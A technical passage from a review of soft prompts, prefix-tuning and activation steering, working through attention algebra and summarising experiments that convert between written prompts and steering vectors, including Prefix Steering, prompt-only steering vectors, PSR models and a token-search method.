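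Suppose v goes onto every content token, including the one whose output the head is computing. The score between tokens i and j is (hᵢ + v)ᵀH(hⱼ + v), with H now the product of this layer's query and key matrices. Multiplying it out gives four terms. Two of them, hᵢᵀHv and vᵀHv, are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. The term vᵀHhⱼ differs from token to token, and it multiplies the weight of token j by exp(vᵀHhⱼ / √d_k). Every value also gains the constant W_V v. The head's output becomes

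new = (mean of the old values under the changed weights) + W_V v

Suppose the content tokens are the same as before, and v leaves the first token's weight at 2, raises the second's from 1 to 4, and adds 0.5 to both values. The output is (2 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.833, and the ratio of attention on the first token to attention on the second is now 1 to 2 instead of 2 to 1. In this layer, a soft prompt could also produce an output of 0.833, but it couldn't reverse that ratio.

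Steering one existing token can also produce the same output as adding a soft token. Raising the first content token's weight to 5 and its value to 2.8 gives 14/6 ≈ 2.333, matching the output with the soft token. Zhu and Zhu prove that this kind of match is possible for a single layer.

A soft prompt differs most from a steering vector in the layer where the intervention begins. In its first attention step, a soft prompt adds a vector, made up of the λ(u − old) terms of all the heads, to the residual stream of every content token. That vector then enters the MLP and all later queries, keys and values just as a steering vector would. The two still differ because the experimenter sets a steering vector's direction and strength, usually the same for every token, while a soft prompt's addition depends on how each token's queries match the soft tokens' keys.

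A soft prompt also changes the queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at its own positions, as the placeholder identity implies. Later tokens attend only to the keys and values at those positions. The soft tokens' queries and MLP inputs affect later tokens by determining the keys and values in the layers above.

### A soft prompt as a restricted form of prefix-tuning

In a model that generates text from left to right, those keys and values don't depend on the user's text at all, as long as the soft prompt comes first:

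1. At layer 0 the states of the soft tokens are p₁ to pₘ, whatever the question is.
2. In the first layer, a soft token can attend only to itself and the soft tokens before it. The MLP processes each position separately. The states that leave the layer therefore depend only on p₁ to pₘ.
3. The same argument applies to the next layer, and so on to the top.

Each soft token thus has one key and one value per head at every layer, and they are the same for every question. We can compute them once, store them and discard the soft prompt. If the model receives the stored pairs along with the question, each content token computes attention with the same queries, keys and values as before, so the output is the same.

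Prefix-tuning fits the stored keys and values at every layer. Every soft prompt of this kind is therefore a prefix, as Petrov and colleagues point out, but most prefixes don't correspond to any soft prompt. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and vectors of length 1,024, a ten-vector soft prompt has 10,240 free parameters, and prefix-tuning at the same ten positions has 24 × 2 × 10 × 1,024 = 491,520. At layer 12, a soft prompt can have only the key-value pairs that the earlier layers compute from its embeddings, while a prefix could hold a pair that the model would never compute.

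Li and colleagues prove the equivalence in full, following the three steps above. Their technical report hasn't been peer reviewed, but the proof is short enough to check by hand. The proof also requires the question to keep the position numbers it had when it followed the soft prompt. If the numbering restarts from zero, the distances between the question and the stored keys are wrong. In a numerical check, the two versions agreed to within rounding error with the correct positions and differed by 1.3 without them. In models with rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, rotating the stored keys back by m positions also corrects the distances.

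A written system prompt also comes first, so it too amounts to a fixed set of keys and values. In 2021, Li and Liang ranked discrete prompts as the least expressive, followed by fitted embeddings and then prefix-tuning as the most expressive.

### The embedding-only experiment of 2021

Li and Liang tested how much the restriction reduces performance by fitting different numbers of embeddings for GPT-2 Medium on the restaurant-data task. They also tried an "infix", which has fitted keys and values at every layer, like the full prefix, but sits between the input table and the sentence to be written.

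| Version | Positions | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prefix | | 69.7 | 2.49 |
| Embeddings only | 1 | 48.1 | 1.10 |
| Embeddings only | 10 | 62.2 | 1.75 |
| Embeddings only | 20 | 61.9 | 1.85 |
| Infix | 1 | 67.9 | 2.42 |
| Infix | 10 | 67.2 | 2.40 |
| Infix | 20 | 66.7 | 2.42 |

CIDEr, like BLEU, measures overlap with reference sentences. Retraining all the weights scored 68.2 on BLEU.

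Li and Liang concluded that fitting the embeddings alone isn't expressive enough. Their comparison doesn't control for size, since the full prefix had about 250,000 parameters and the 20 embeddings had about 20,000. But size can't be the whole explanation, because going from 10 embeddings to 20 doubled the number of parameters without improving BLEU. A single infix position, with about 49,000 parameters spread over the layers, did better than 10 or 20 embeddings.

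Some of the gap may come from training. The researchers found that fitting even the full prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values. They instead trained a smaller matrix together with a large network that turned it into the prefix, and needed only the prefix after training. Embeddings are harder to fit, because their effect has to pass through every layer before it reaches the answer.

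Model size seems to matter too. Lester and colleagues matched full retraining by fitting only the embeddings once T5 reached 11 billion parameters, whereas GPT-2 Medium has 345 million. That doesn't settle the matter for GPT-style models, because T5's encoder, the part that processes the input, is bidirectional, meaning that every position can attend to every other. Its soft tokens attend to the user's text from the first layer on, so step 2 of the argument above fails. Li and colleagues state that the equivalence doesn't extend to bidirectional encoders with two or more layers. The soft prompts in T5 could therefore adapt to the question, unlike a soft prompt at the start of a GPT-style model, whose keys and values are fixed.

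### A soft prompt after the user's text

In a GPT-style model, a soft prompt placed after the question can also adapt to it. If one soft token follows the two content tokens from the first example, with the same weights of 2, 1 and 3 and the same values, its own head output in the first layer is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / 6 = 2.333. If a different question gave the first content token the value 0 instead of 1, the output would be 2.0. The soft token's state after the first layer therefore differs between the two questions, and so do its key and value in the second layer. If the same soft token came first, it could attend only to itself, so its output would be 4 whatever the user wrote.

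The fitted vectors are the same for every question, whether the soft prompt comes before or after the text. Before the text, they produce a fixed set of keys and values. After it, they also produce queries, which determine what the soft prompt takes from the text. *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) studies this second role in a one-layer model where only a few input tokens are relevant to the task, and proves that gradient descent can find a prompt that attends to them.

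A soft prompt placed after the user's tokens can't change their states, and neither can a written instruction in the same place. The soft prompt can influence the answer through its keys and values, which later tokens attend to, and, if it occupies the last position, through the prediction of the first answer token. A soft prompt at the front can change how the model processes the question, but its own states can't depend on what the question is.

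The infix scores are poor evidence about which placement is better. The infix scored 2 to 3 BLEU points below the full prefix, which Li and Liang attribute to its inability to affect the states of the input. But their infix consists of fixed keys and values at every layer, so it also can't use the text before it, which is the advantage a later placement could offer.

Petrov and colleagues make the same distinction about their own theory. Its limits apply to fixed keys and values placed after the text but may not apply to soft prompts placed there. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such soft prompts are more expressive, which affects how to interpret work on steering with fitted tokens. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* places its vectors after the prompt, so their states in the upper layers depend on what the user asked, whereas ordinary steering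 adds the same vector for every question.

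## Steering only the prompt tokens

A soft prompt enters the model once, before the answer begins, and attention carries its effect to later tokens. Activation steering usually adds the same vector to every token the model generates, but it can instead add the vector to a few prompt tokens and let the model write the answer without further changes. The effect must then reach most of the answer as a prompt's does, through earlier positions that later tokens attend to.

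### One steered token in place of an added token

Zhu and Zhu ask when the two methods give the same result in a single attention head. The comparison uses one query q and two runs. In the first run, a prompt token p follows the user's text. In the second, there is no p, and the experimenter adds a vector v to t, the last token of the text.

The head's output is a sum of weighted values divided by a sum of weights. Tokens t and p together contribute w_t u_t + w_p u_p to the sum of weighted values and w_t + w_p to the sum of weights. The steered token makes the same contribution alone if it has

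new weight = w_t + w_p

new value = (w_t u_t + w_p u_p) / (w_t + w_p)

All other tokens are the same in both runs, so the outputs are then equal. The difficulty is that v changes the key and the value of t at the same time. Zhu and Zhu build v in three steps:

1. Let s = w_p / (w_t + w_p), the share of the pair's attention that goes to p, and add s(h_p − h_t) to the state h_t. The value is a linear function of the state, so it moves exactly to the weighted mean.
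2. This step also changes the key, and with it the weight, usually by the wrong amount. The attention score, q · k / √d_k, has to rise by ln((w_t + w_p) / w_t).
3. Make up the difference with a direction z that the value matrix maps to zero (W_V z = 0) but that does change the score (q · W_K z ≠ 0). Adding a multiple of z adjusts the weight and leaves the value alone.

The result is

v = s(h_p − h_t) + cz

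c = [√d_k ln((w_t + w_p) / w_t) − s q · W_K(h_p − h_t)] / (q · W_K z)

A suitable z normally exists. For example, if a head's value vector has 128 entries and the state has 4,096, W_V maps thousands of directions to zero, and only one of them has to affect the score.

The earlier example with two content tokens and a soft token illustrates the construction. Suppose each state consists of two numbers, and the head uses the first as the value and the second as the key. With q = 1 and d_k = 1, a token's weight is e raised to its key.

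| Token | State | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First content token | (1, 0.693) | 2 | 1 |
| Last content token, t | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Added token, p | (4, 1.099) | 3 | 4 |

With p added, the output is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / 6 = 2.333. To get the same output without p, the first step uses s = ¾ and adds ¾ × (4, 1.099) = (3, 0.824) to t, which brings the value to the required 3. The weight must rise from 1 to 4, which takes a key of ln 4 = 1.386, so the key is still 0.562 too small. Adding 0.562z, where z = (0, 1), closes this gap without changing the value. The steering vector is therefore v = (3, 1.386), and the output is (2 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 6 = 2.333.

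The theorem covers soft tokens as well as written ones, because the added token p enters the algebra only through its state h_p. That state can be the embedding of a vocabulary token or a vector found by gradient descent. Zhu and Zhu compare a prompt placed after the text with steering the last input token. For a prompt placed before the text, as soft prompts usually are, the counterpart is steering the first input token.

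### Where the match breaks down

The vector v depends on the query, and every generated token has its own query. Keeping v = (3, 1.386) and changing only q gives:

| Query | Output with p added | Output with t steered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.333 | 2.333 |
| 0.5 | 2.012 | 2.172 |
| −1 | 1.000 | 1.667 |

In a real head the query has many dimensions, and the match is less fragile than in this example. It holds under any change to the query that is perpendicular to both W_K(h_p − h_t) and W_K v, which leaves at least 126 free dimensions in a head with 128-dimensional queries. But these two directions determine how strongly a token attends to p relative to t and how much steering multiplies t's weight. Tokens that differ in how much they attend to the prompt will differ along them. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the matching set. The error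 also never exceeds the largest distance between any two of the original values.

The theorem extends to prompts of several tokens and to steering several positions with the same v, but each extra token can add another direction in which the query must not change. With a 20-token instruction and one steered token, there can be 21 such directions, which leaves 107 of the query's 128 dimensions free. Once the number of tokens approaches the dimension of the query, there may be no direction left in which the query can change.

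Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with 100 examples. The theorem leaves out the normalisation and position encodings in real attention, so they fitted a vector that approximately matched the prompted output. They used four prompt tokens and steered one input token and three generated ones. The error was very small at the query they fitted the vector for, and it grew as they moved the query away along the sensitive directions. Lengthening the prompt or steering more tokens tended to increase the error.

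Multiple heads add another problem because they all read the same state, so one vector has to satisfy them all. In a standard transformer, the values of all heads together have as many entries as the state, so matching every value will generally fix all the entries of v and leave no direction z for adjusting the weights. A match may still exist, because the two conditions on weight and value are sufficient but not necessary. Zhu and Zhu construct a case where a common vector exists although the conditions conflict.

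They also construct an example where no single steering vector works for both heads. Each state has two numbers. Head 1 uses the first as its value and the second as its key, while head 2 does the reverse. The tokens t and p both have the state (−1, −1), and one other token has the state (0, 0). With p added, both heads output −0.424. To match this by steering t alone, its numbers would have to become more negative, but each number is a value in one head and a key in the other, so lowering it also lowers t's attention weight in the other head. Steering can't bring two equal outputs below about −0.278. A separate vector for each head could match both outputs, and the matrix W_O, which combines the heads, can sometimes cancel such mismatches.

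The theorem covers only one layer, with all other states held fixed. Zhu and Zhu suggest that one could look for a separate vector at each layer.

Despite these limits, the construction is related to the vectors people use in practice. Zhu and Zhu solved numerically for one vector that would imitate a written safety instruction across all heads of OLMo 3 7B at the first generated token. It pointed partly in the same direction as a difference-in-means vector for safety at every layer they checked. They used the difference-in-means vector in their tests of behaviour because it is the same for all inputs, whereas a matching vector has to be recomputed for each one.

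### Prefix Steering

In those tests, Zhu and Zhu add a steering vector only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next few. They call this Prefix Steering. Unlike prefix-tuning, it adds no positions.

They ran it on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion weights and on OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. There were five tasks:

- refusing harmful requests
- writing with positive sentiment
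- writing politely
- ending a mathematical solution with the answer in a box
- ending it with the answer in plain text

For the first three tasks, they computed the vector from 100 sentences with the property and 100 without it. For the formatting tasks, they took the model's mean state on problems with the formatting instruction and subtracted its mean state on the same problems without it. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on the mathematics problems themselves in the formatting tasks, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, in the others.

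They compared steering at one token and at five tokens with steering at every token, a written system prompt, and the unmodified model. The steering strength ranged from 0.01 to 10 times the typical length of a residual stream vector. They used 50 tuning examples to pick the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's accuracy.

Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave and generally reduced accuracy less, though full steering gave stronger control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, steering a longer span brought modest gains in refusals and a larger loss of accuracy. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but with some loss of accuracy. The pattern also held for COAST, which rotates the state to a chosen angle with the steering direction instead of adding a vector.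 On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tried strengths that fade over time or adapt to the model's state, but none was consistently better than steering only a few tokens on both control and accuracy.

Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so the instruction to do so fits this tendency and the instruction to use plain text goes against it. Steering did better on plain-text answers even though the steering vector came from the effect of a written instruction. One possible reason is that an experimenter can multiply the vector's strength, whereas the model determines how strongly an instruction affects its output.

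The comparison gives steering an advantage, though. Each steering method's result is the best from at least 36 combinations of layer and strength, while each task had only one written prompt, such as "Respond with clearly positive sentiment." Trying 36 wordings might have produced a better prompt.

### A vector trained for four prompt tokens

Zhu and Zhu applied an existing kind of vector over a shorter span, whereas *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains a prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV) for the prompt tokens from the start. The paper tests it on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept, such as references to programming constructs, into its answers. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores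 zero on any of them scores zero overall.

Each concept has 72 training examples, each pairing an ordinary instruction with an answer that contains the concept. Gradient descent adjusts the vector to make those answers more probable. Prompt tuning uses the same loss but differs in where the fitted vector enters the model.

Training also sets the strength α, which is difficult. When earlier researchers held α at 1 during training, the vectors scored only 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B. A later method samples α during training and then searches for the best value for each concept. Bao (2026) reports in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, a blog post about the paper, that this search requires 140 sampled answers per concept.

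Another approach trains α and the direction v together using Adam, an optimiser that changes each trained number by roughly its learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. For αv to stay in proportion to the state as models get wider, and for both factors to contribute to each update, the product of the two learning rates must stay constant. If the state has n entries, those of v start at about 1/√n and α starts at a multiple of √n. For Gemma-2-2B, √n is 48. The results were sensitive to these settings, and the best ones had a higher learning rate for α than for v.

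They then varied which prompt tokens received the vector. On Gemma-2-9B, with ten concepts and prompts of 17 tokens on average, the scores were:

| Tokens steered | Overall score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, including the answer | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| Whole prompt | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| First two | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Last two | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| First two and last two | 0.92 | 1.14 |

Steering the whole prompt put the concept into the answers most reliably but made the answers worse in other ways. Steering four tokens did best overall, and this was also true on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B. These are the best scores from a search over training settings, so they are somewhat optimistic.

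The larger evaluation used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. The trained vectors in this table were learned with a preference loss, which rewards the model for ranking an answer that contains the concept above one that doesn't.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Difference in means, every token | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
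| Trained vector, every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

On all three models, the prompt-only vector beat the same kind of vector applied to every token. It also beat the written prompt on two of them, by a small margin on Qwen, but clearly lost to it on Gemma-2-9B.

The side effects differed much more. The researchers measured accuracy on short versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while steering towards 50 different concepts. On Qwen2.5-32B, arithmetic accuracy fell from 97.0 per cent without steering to 6.6 per cent with a vector on every token. It was 78.2 per cent with the vector on four prompt tokens and 93.4 per cent with a written prompt. Some loss is expected because a model that has to mention multimedia while doing arithmetic is working on two tasks. But prompting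 created the same conflict and reduced accuracy far less.

Bao illustrates the damage with a model steered towards video and multimedia and asked about a book on clear thinking. With the vector applied to every token, the model described the videos contained in the book. With the vector applied only to the prompt, it said that the book often serves as the basis for videos.

### Editing template tokens or adding positions

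Neither the paper nor the blog post compares these vectors with a soft prompt. Bao sets prefix-tuning aside as "essentially the soft prompt approach", which expands the context, whereas steering changes existing states in place. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* argues that prefix-tuning works mainly by shifting attention towards the fitted positions, and that the resulting loss of attention to the original text could harm the model's abilities. It also argues that changing attention outputs is likely to be less effective than changing the residual stream.

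Expanding and editing are different, as the account of added positions showed, but the difference is small here because of which tokens PrOSV edits. A chat model wraps each instruction in a fixed template. In Gemma 2's template, the first two tokens mark the start of the text and the start of a turn, and the last two are the word "model" and a line break. PrOSV steers these four tokens, which are the same for every question and are not part of the user's text.

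The first two tokens can attend only to the template, so their keys and values are the same for every question, even after the fixed vector is added. The same is true of a soft prompt placed first. At these positions, the trained vector amounts to fixed key-value pairs in the layers above the insertion point, which is a restricted form of prefix-tuning. If the vector were added at layer 0, the template tokens would act as placeholders and the result would be exactly a soft prompt.

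The last two tokens, by contrast, come after the question, so their states depend on it. Bao argues that these states, too, are nearly the same across prompts, and supports this by comparing PrOSV with LoReFT, which can adapt its change to each state. When trained on one concept in Gemma-2-2B, the two methods had almost identical loss curves, and their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.96. This evidence is indirect and comes from a single concept. The last token's state must also come to reflect the question at some layer, because the model uses it to predict the first word of the answer.

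The argument about attention is also weaker for PrOSV than for steering in general. The researchers say that PrOSV works mainly by changing the stored keys and values of the prompt. As in the matching theorem, a steered token with a changed key can draw attention away from other tokens. The last prompt token is an exception because its state also directly affects the first answer token.

It would be easy to compare the trained vector for Gemma-2-2B directly with a soft prompt of one vector, since the first has 2,305 parameters, counting α, and the second has 2,304. Training both on the same 72 examples with the same loss would show how much the insertion point matters. The closest test in the paper uses a method that adds fixed vectors to the stored keys and values at every layer. It scored 0.180 on Qwen2.5-32B, but the researchers computed those vectors without training and tried only one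 strength.

### How long an intervention has to last

Zhu and Zhu also ask whether a stronger push at one token can replace a weaker one at many. Suppose full steering adds λv at a set of positions, and the alternative adds βv at only one of them, j. If steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, the two give a head the same output when

β = λ × (total attention weight on all the steered positions) / (weight on position j)

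If two steered positions receive attention in a 1 to 3 ratio, steering only the first takes four times the strength to match steering both. If 128 positions receive equal attention, steering only one takes 128 times the strength. If steering changes the attention weights, the match is inexact, with an error bounded by a term proportional to the change. Zhu and Zhu tried different strengths for imitating 128 steered tokens with one on OLMo 3 7B, and this formula predicted which worked best. But matching full steering isn't necessarily desirable, since a perfect imitation could also reproduce its side effects.

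The formula also depends on the share of attention that later tokens give to position j, which can shrink as the text gets longer. The arithmetic prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with about 20 in the main tests, so they test whether a short intervention still works. The scores below are the overall AxBench scores for the answers to these prompts.

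| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Trained vector, every token | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Steering four tokens scored well below steering every token on the Gemma models, but above it on Qwen. The researchers' explanation is that as models become larger and more capable, the prompt-only vector gets better at putting the concept into answers while the text stays good. Steering every token consistently degraded the text. The written prompt did best on all three models even though it also acts only through the context, so acting once at the start isn't in itself a weakness over long inputs. The written prompt may do better because its roughly 100 tokens give later tokens more to attend to.

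Continued steering has an advantage when the context works against it. When the researchers added requests to avoid the concept to the user's instruction, prompting resisted them least and steering every token resisted them most. The prompt-only vectors balanced resistance and accuracy better than steering every token.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* argues that steering vectors made for the whole sequence can't simply be moved to a few prompt tokens, because the best direction differs. Zhu and Zhu, however, often succeeded with ordinary difference-in-means vectors applied at the last prompt token. They computed the vectors at that same token and searched for a suitable strength. They also steered broad properties such as politeness and refusal, which the first paper describes as easier to steer than specific content. Both results may therefore be right. Steering a few tokens may be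 enough to change the general manner of answering, while steering toward a particular topic may require a specially trained vector.

It is also unclear what sustains the effect once steering stops. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, they steer only the last prompt token of a request for drug synthesis instructions, and the model begins with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. The rest of the refusal might come from the altered state of the prompt token, which the model can still attend to, or from the word "Sorry", which a refusal would naturally follow. The formatting tasks seem to favour the altered state, since the answer's format appears only after a long stretch of reasoning that needn't mention it. Zhu and Zhu don't claim to have separated the two explanations. Having an unsteered model continue from the same opening words would help to separate them. If it refuses just as often, the generated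 text accounts for the effect without the steered state.

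## Experiments that turn prompts into steering vectors and steering vectors into prompts

Zhu and Zhu's theorem converts a prompt token into a steering vector for one attention head in one layer. Two projects from 2026 tried converting between prompts and steering vectors in whole models. *Steer Like the LLM* trains small interventions to imitate the effect of a written instruction. Akar's bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich goes the other way and searches for a sequence of tokens that imitates a steering vector.

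### The change that a prompt makes to the hidden states

*Steer Like the LLM* defines the effect of a prompt as Δ, the difference between a token's states with and without the instruction. To measure Δ on the answer's tokens, the researchers have the model answer the question with the instruction in the prompt, then run the same answer, y′, through the model after the question alone.

The second run contains an answer that the model might never have written without the instruction. If the instruction asks for flattery, the flattering words appear in both runs, so much of their influence on later tokens cancels out. The remainder is mostly the effect of the instruction itself, beyond that of the words already written.

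To separate one layer's contribution from the accumulated effect, the researchers give that layer the prompted run's states from the layer below, but replace the instruction tokens' states with states from an unsteered run.

A written instruction would act exactly like an ordinary steering vector if Δ had the same direction and length at every token. The researchers take the constant direction as a working assumption, based on the linear representation hypothesis, but their measurements show that the length varies. When they told Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, meaning to tell users what they want to hear, Δ at layer 16 was large at some answer tokens and close to zero at others. It tended to be large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it. Some variation is to be expected, because the share of attention λ that an instruction receives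 differs from token to token.

The effect is also uneven across layers. Layers that affected many tokens alternated with layers that contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer chosen for single-layer steering was the last one with a large contribution or the one right after it. The total effect began to level off at about the same depth. This may partly explain why a steering vector works best at a particular layer, since that is roughly where the prompt's own changes end.

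### A steering vector with a different strength at each token

The researchers built Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models to reproduce this unevenness. A PSR model keeps a single direction z for each layer but computes the strength from the token's own state:

strength(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

h ← h + α × strength(h) × z

The vectors w and z and the number b are trained, and the experimenter can still adjust the overall strength α. If w · h + b is −0.4, 0.3 and 2.5 at three tokens, the model adds nothing to the first, 0.3z to the second and 2.5z to the third. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount to all three. The method is called rank-1 because every change is a multiple of z.

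The strength formula resembles an attention score, with w corresponding to the instruction's key. Tang and colleagues' offset network with one hidden unit has the same form, but it operates at layer 0 and also adds a constant vector.

A PSR model can act at one layer or at all of them. For Gemma-2-2B, it has 2 × 2,304 + 1 = 4,609 parameters when it acts at one layer and 119,834 when it acts at all 26. A soft prompt of 20 vectors for the same model has 46,080 parameters.

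The researchers compared two training losses. One is the squared difference between the states under the PSR model and the states under the written prompt, summed over the steered layer and every later one. The other is the prompt-tuning loss, which decreases as the model assigns more probability to the answer y′, regardless of the states in between. Both use gradients through the model, so these vectors are fitted to its weights, even though the prompt they imitate was not.

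### Persona traits

The first test used three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, the model answered 20 training questions under each of five instructions that elicit the trait. It answered each combination ten times, giving 1,000 prompted answers per trait. The researchers discarded answers that a judge model found incoherent or lacking in the trait, so the PSR models learned only from cases where prompting had worked. This may help them outperform the prompt itself.

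Increasing the steering strength α brings out more of a trait but makes the text less coherent. To compare methods fairly, the researchers adjusted α until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, and scored how strongly the trait came through on 20 new questions. All the trained vectors in this table were trained with the state-matching loss.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
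|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At one layer, letting the steering strength vary from token to token added 9 to 25 points. This still did not match the written instruction, although the single-layer PSR models came much closer or surpassed it when the researchers accepted less coherent text.

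Once it steered at every layer, PSR beat the written instruction on all three models, narrowly on the two Llamas and clearly on Qwen. But vectors of constant strength at every layer did almost as well, and better on the smallest model. Most of the gain over single-layer steering therefore seems to come from steering at every layer, and varying the strength then matters less. The constant vectors did seem easier to overdo, since both trait expression and coherence fell when α was too high.

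### Instructions about format

In the second test, the researchers asked for answers in a particular format, such as all lowercase or without commas. They kept α at 1 and used a script to check whether each answer complied. The table gives the percentage that did.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
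| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Constant strength, one layer, trained on answers | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| PSR, one layer, trained on answers | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, one layer, trained on states | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| PSR, all layers, trained on answers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| PSR, all layers, trained on states | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |

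Here the strength at each token mattered a great deal. A constant vector at one layer had almost no effect on three of the four models, but a PSR model with the same loss at the same layer raised compliance to 55–66 per cent. This may be because a format instruction applies at particular moments, such as when the model is about to write a comma or start a new section.

The written instruction scored higher than every steering method on Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-9B, by nearly 14 points on Gemma-2-9B. On the other two models, the best steering method scored higher than the instruction, though by only two points on Gemma-2-2B.

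For several types of instruction, the state-matching loss barely improved during training, which suggests that the prompt's effect on the states does not lie along a single direction in each layer. Training on the answers worked better in most cases because it only requires the right output. The paper proposes using several directions per layer, a natural next test.

Part of the gap arises because five of the instruction types take an argument, as in "Include two sections", and a single vector for "several sections" can't specify how many. Without those types, the all-layer PSR models trained on answers beat the written instruction on three of the four models, for example by 78.8 to 67.6 on Phi-3-mini. On Gemma-2-9B the instruction still did better, by 85.4 to 78.1, and its answers were more coherent.

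Adding a single-layer PSR model to the written instruction raised compliance to between 83 and 93 per cent across the four models, but made their output somewhat less coherent. The instruction alone had evidently not produced the highest compliance the models could reach.

### How closely the imitation follows the prompt

A PSR model could produce the right answers without reproducing what the prompt does inside the network. To test this, the researchers used a relative error:

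relative error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(method)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

The error is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for no steering, since Δ(method) is then zero. An error above 1 means that the steered states are further from the prompted ones than the unsteered states are.

The average relative error of ordinary steering can easily exceed 1. Suppose a prompt moves one token's state by 10 units and the next one's by 0.5, and a constant vector moves both by 5 in the correct direction. The relative errors are 5/10 = 0.5 and 4.5/0.5 = 9, which average 4.75. The vector has the right direction and nearly the right average strength, but it leaves the second token's state nine times as far from its target as no steering would.

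In Llama-3.2-3B steered towards sycophancy, the methods that act at one layer had an error above 1 at that layer. In later layers the error fell below 1, and the pattern of strong and weak changes across the tokens began to look like the prompt's. The later layers seem to undo some of the unnatural change and keep the part that matters for the trait. This could explain why a constant vector can work reasonably well even though it doesn't resemble the effect of a prompt at the layer where it is added.

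To judge whether an error is small, the researchers measured how far apart the states produced by the five instructions for the same trait were. Instructions that ask for the same thing in different words also give different Δs, and that difference presumably matters little for behaviour. From layer 10 upward, the all-layer PSR model trained on states was closer to the prompted states than an equivalent prompt was. The constant vectors at all layers also came close.

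This result is weaker than it sounds, because the PSR model could beat the equivalent prompts by learning only the average effect of the five instructions. Its training answers came from all five, and a squared-error loss pulls it towards that average. If the five effects scatter at random around a common mean at a typical distance σ, two of them lie about 1.4σ apart, but each lies only σ from the mean.

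The all-layer PSR vectors and the all-layer constant vectors had low cosine similarity, even at layers where both methods closely reproduced the prompted states, so quite different sets of vectors can lead to nearly the same states. The researchers conclude that the vector at a given layer needn't reflect what the prompt does there, because training shapes all the layers' vectors together. They recommend studying a single layer by replacing the prompt's effect only at that layer and leaving the prompt in place for the others.

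*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, found that no activation steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt without doing more damage overall. It tested the methods at a range of strengths on concepts like those in AxBench, where the all-layer PSR model had scored above prompting, and measured side effects on fluency, mathematics, knowledge, safety and truthfulness. On Gemma-2-9B, the all-layer PSR model raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. The coherence score in the persona tests would not detect damage to skills such as arithmetic.

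### Searching for tokens that imitate a steering vector

Going from steering to prompting, the aim is to find an input that puts the model into the states that a steering vector would have produced. Akar did this for the behaviour of answering English questions in German. The method, ActGCG, takes the difference-in-means vectors for German and the following steps:

1. Steer the model as in Akar's test of the vector itself, adding αv only at the chat-template tokens before the answer and at four layers (10, 14, 18 and 22 in Gemma-2-2B). Record the resulting states t at those tokens as the target.
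2. Put a suffix s of 20 tokens after the question, run the model without steering, and record the states a at the same template tokens.
3. Compute the loss, which is the squared distance summed over the four layers ℓ and the template positions p:

   L(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_p ‖a(ℓ, p) − t(ℓ, p)‖²

4. Change one token of the suffix with greedy coordinate gradient search, keeping the best of 512 candidate swaps, and repeat for 250 steps.

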